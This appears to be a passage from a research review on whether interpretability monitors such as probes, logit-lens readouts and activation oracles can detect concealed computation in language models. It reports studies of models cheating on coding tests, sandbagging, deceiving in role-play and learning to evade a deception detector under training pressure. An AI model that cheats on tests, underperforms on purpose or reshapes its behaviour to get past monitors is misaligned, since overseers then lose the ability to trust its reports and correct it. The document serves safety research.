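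The study covers one layer of one model, and the model had been instructed to tell the falsehoods. The method also depends on how well the autoencoder reproduces the activation, and here its normalised squared error was 21%. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a second probe, in Qwen3-8B, which detects code that cheats on its tests. When they replaced the activation with the sum of features, the probe kept only 26% of its score. Removing the features that the probe seemed to read flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. The researchers therefore drew no causal conclusions from this case.

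The main experiment only partly tests the use clause of the causal definition. Deleting features shows that they influence the answer, but only a swap could show that the answer changes with the statement's truth in the way it should. The shift in the probe's score measures causal reading, but the reading clause concerns ordinary runs. On those runs the probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, so it had no blind spot, and nobody had trained Gemma against it. The study therefore contains no case of concealment, even though the features that rank highest for the probe differ from those that matter most for the model's answer.

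### Unwritten computation that stays readable

The case for interpretability monitors is strongest when a model's text reveals little about how it reached its answer. Some models now use latent reasoning, which replaces written steps with a few vectors that the model feeds back into itself. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether this makes a model harder to monitor.

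They asked versions of a small Llama model each question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. The hint was always correct. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Some models rarely relied on hints at first, so the researchers trained all the models to follow them. The monitors then had to detect reliance using only the run with the hint.

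On maths problems, a probe on the activations at the answer detected reliance on a hint about equally well for latent and written reasoning. In both cases, the probability that it scored a hint-reliant answer above another answer was about 0.9. A monitor that read the written reasoning also did well, because 79% of hint-reliant answers contradicted the calculation before them, compared with 4% of other answers. On common-sense questions the rates were only 26% and 7%, since a model can usually find a plausible argument for whatever answer the hint suggests. Reading the text helped less there, and the probe was again the best monitor for most models.

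The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Its performance fell by at most 5 points on a second set of maths problems, but on a second set of common-sense questions it fell from about 0.78 to 0.53 for one of the latent models, which is barely better than chance.

Whether a model relied on a hint is a causal fact, because it depends on what the model would have answered without the hint. But the probe might read a by-product of the hint, such as the model's confidence, rather than the representation through which the hint affected the answer. Ferreira and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their experiment tests what the probe can read but not whether the model uses it.

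Models can also calculate while writing nothing meaningful. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large model with public weights, from 54% to 72% on questions that add a number to a recalled fact, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Kimi K2, another large model, also improved.

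To find out what the models were calculating, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, converting an activation into token probabilities, and applies it to activations from earlier layers. They subtracted whatever appeared on every question, collected the 50 strongest tokens, and asked a second language model to infer what the first had been computing. This recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, without any training on labelled examples. However, the second model could sometimes identify the values even when they were missing from the lists. On questions that add two recalled facts, Brauer and colleagues replaced both correct numbers in the lists with random ones, and the second model still identified both in 39% of cases for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi. It may have worked them out from other tokens in the lists, such as the names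 of chemical elements.

They also tested whether DeepSeek used the information they had read. A language model stores vectors for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. Brauer and colleagues replaced the filler tokens' vectors in a base run with those from a source run. Suppose the base question is Mozart's age at death plus 20 (55) and the source question is the atomic number of tungsten plus 20 (94). If the filler controls the answer, the swap should change it from 55 to 94.

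Across 500 such pairs, the swap typically raised the source's answer from 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, an interchange intervention accuracy far below a cutoff of 95%. The model may also retrieve the fact directly from the question, which the swap did not change.

In a further experiment on sums of two facts, swapping only the 12 filler positions where the logit lens had found the first number produced 93% of the effect of swapping all the filler positions. Swapping the other 41 did little. The logit lens had therefore found the positions responsible for most of the effect, which is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone that it reads what the models use. But the tasks were simple, with intermediate values that a single word or number can express, and the experiment put no pressure on the models to avoid the readout.

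### Monitors that miss what is there

A monitor can also miss a concept that another method finds in the same activation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on examples of Llama 3.1 8B deceiving someone during role-play, then tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probe scored a deceptive answer above an honest one with probability 0.61. A probe trained on the sandbagging examples reached 0.87, although it could use only 100 directions, all taken from the role-play data.

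The activations therefore contained the information, but the first probe had learned to detect something specific to role-play. When Yoo and Skapars used some labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 of the directions, a probe whose weights were trained only on role-play reached 0.83. They did not test whether the model used any of these directions. Even if it did, the first probe's failure would be a blind spot caused by the choice of training data, not concealment, because the model had not adapted to the probe.

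Activation oracles can fail in a less obvious way. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, so an overseer can ask it what a model is thinking about without training a new probe for each concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested oracles on a word-guessing game. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the copies.

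The oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in copies of that model more often than oracles trained on a copy did. When the copies were trained only to play the game and give helpful clues, it named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. When the copies had learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the gap was smaller.

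The blind spot depended on which word the oracle was trained on. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

Information about the secret word reached the oracle but was lost before it answered. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations identified the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, and the word's probability rose again when Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23. They do not establish why the information was lost. Perhaps a trace of the word was present throughout the oracle's training but rarely mattered for the questions it had to answer, so the oracle learned not to use it.

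The copies hid their words from the players but not from every activation monitor, since the first oracle scored 94%. The copies finished training before the oracles learned to read them, so no oracle influenced how the copies represented the words. The dependence clause therefore rules out concealment here too. In this case the monitored model shaped the monitor, so a test that checked only the monitored model for changes would miss the cause.

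### Training against a detector

Evidence for the dependence clause has to come from experiments that use the monitor in training. Models can learn to lower a monitor's detection rate when training penalises them for being flagged. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied this in a coding environment where models tend to cheat by writing programs that work only for the known test cases. They distinguish three outcomes of training against a deception detector that reads activations.

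| Outcome | Is the model still deceptive? | What changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No | The model stops cheating |
| Altered activations | Yes | Internal representations no longer trigger the detector |
| Altered policy | Yes | The model's text no longer triggers the detector |

Only altered activations create a gap between representations, because the model still deceives but represents the deception in a form the detector does not read. A model with an altered policy gets past the detector by behaving differently. An overseer who sees only that the detector has stopped flagging answers cannot tell which of the three outcomes occurred.

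Taufeeque and colleagues found that altered activations, which might seem to be the clearest real example of concealment, came from gradual changes in the model's representations during training. These changes occurred whether or not training penalised detection, so a detector can have a blind spot that it did not cause. The dependence clause excludes such blind spots from the definition of concealment. The penalty encouraged only altered policies, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue mathematically that this is to be expected of the kind of reinforcement learning they used.

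This fits the comparison by Fel and colleagues, whose probe kept most of its accuracy when its score served only as a reward for the generated text. But it lost none in training without a penalty, so researchers can't assume a fixed amount of drift and need a comparison run for each kind of training.

Training against a detector can also produce honest models, as Taufeeque and colleagues found when they used large enough penalties both for being detected and for departing from the starting model's behaviour.

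### Testing all three clauses in one model

None of the studies reviewed here tests, in the same model, whether the model uses the information, whether the monitor reads it, and whether the monitor has influenced the model. Brauer and colleagues combined a readout with swaps, but no monitor had influenced their models. Taufeeque and colleagues compared training with and without a detector penalty, but a detector that stops responding does not by itself show that the model still uses what the detector misses.

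For a complete test, researchers would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that the monitor's score would influence only one of them. They would apply the unchanged monitor to both and measure how well it separates true from false answers on ordinary runs. They would also search each copy for a representation it uses, choosing a simple class of alignment maps beforehand and testing the result on new kinds of input.

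The table shows how they could interpret some possible results, with invented numbers. Separation is in percentage points, true and false answers are equally common, and the swaps are equally accurate in both copies.

| Accuracy of the best swap | Separation, trained with the monitor | Separation, trained without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 5 | 80 | Concealment |
| 96% | 5 | 5 | Blind spot that the monitor did not cause |
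| 96% | 80 | 80 | No blind spot |
| 50% | 5 | 80 | The monitor lost a concept that the model may not use |

Because training runs also differ by chance, the researchers would need several such pairs.

The use clause would probably be the hardest to satisfy. Brauer and colleagues' swaps were only 6% accurate on systems of equations, even worse than on recalled facts, and even the well-studied direction for names in GPT-2 would fail a 95% cutoff. Researchers would therefore do best to start with a concept that swaps can control almost completely in the original model, and to set the cutoff for the use clause before measuring what the monitor misses.
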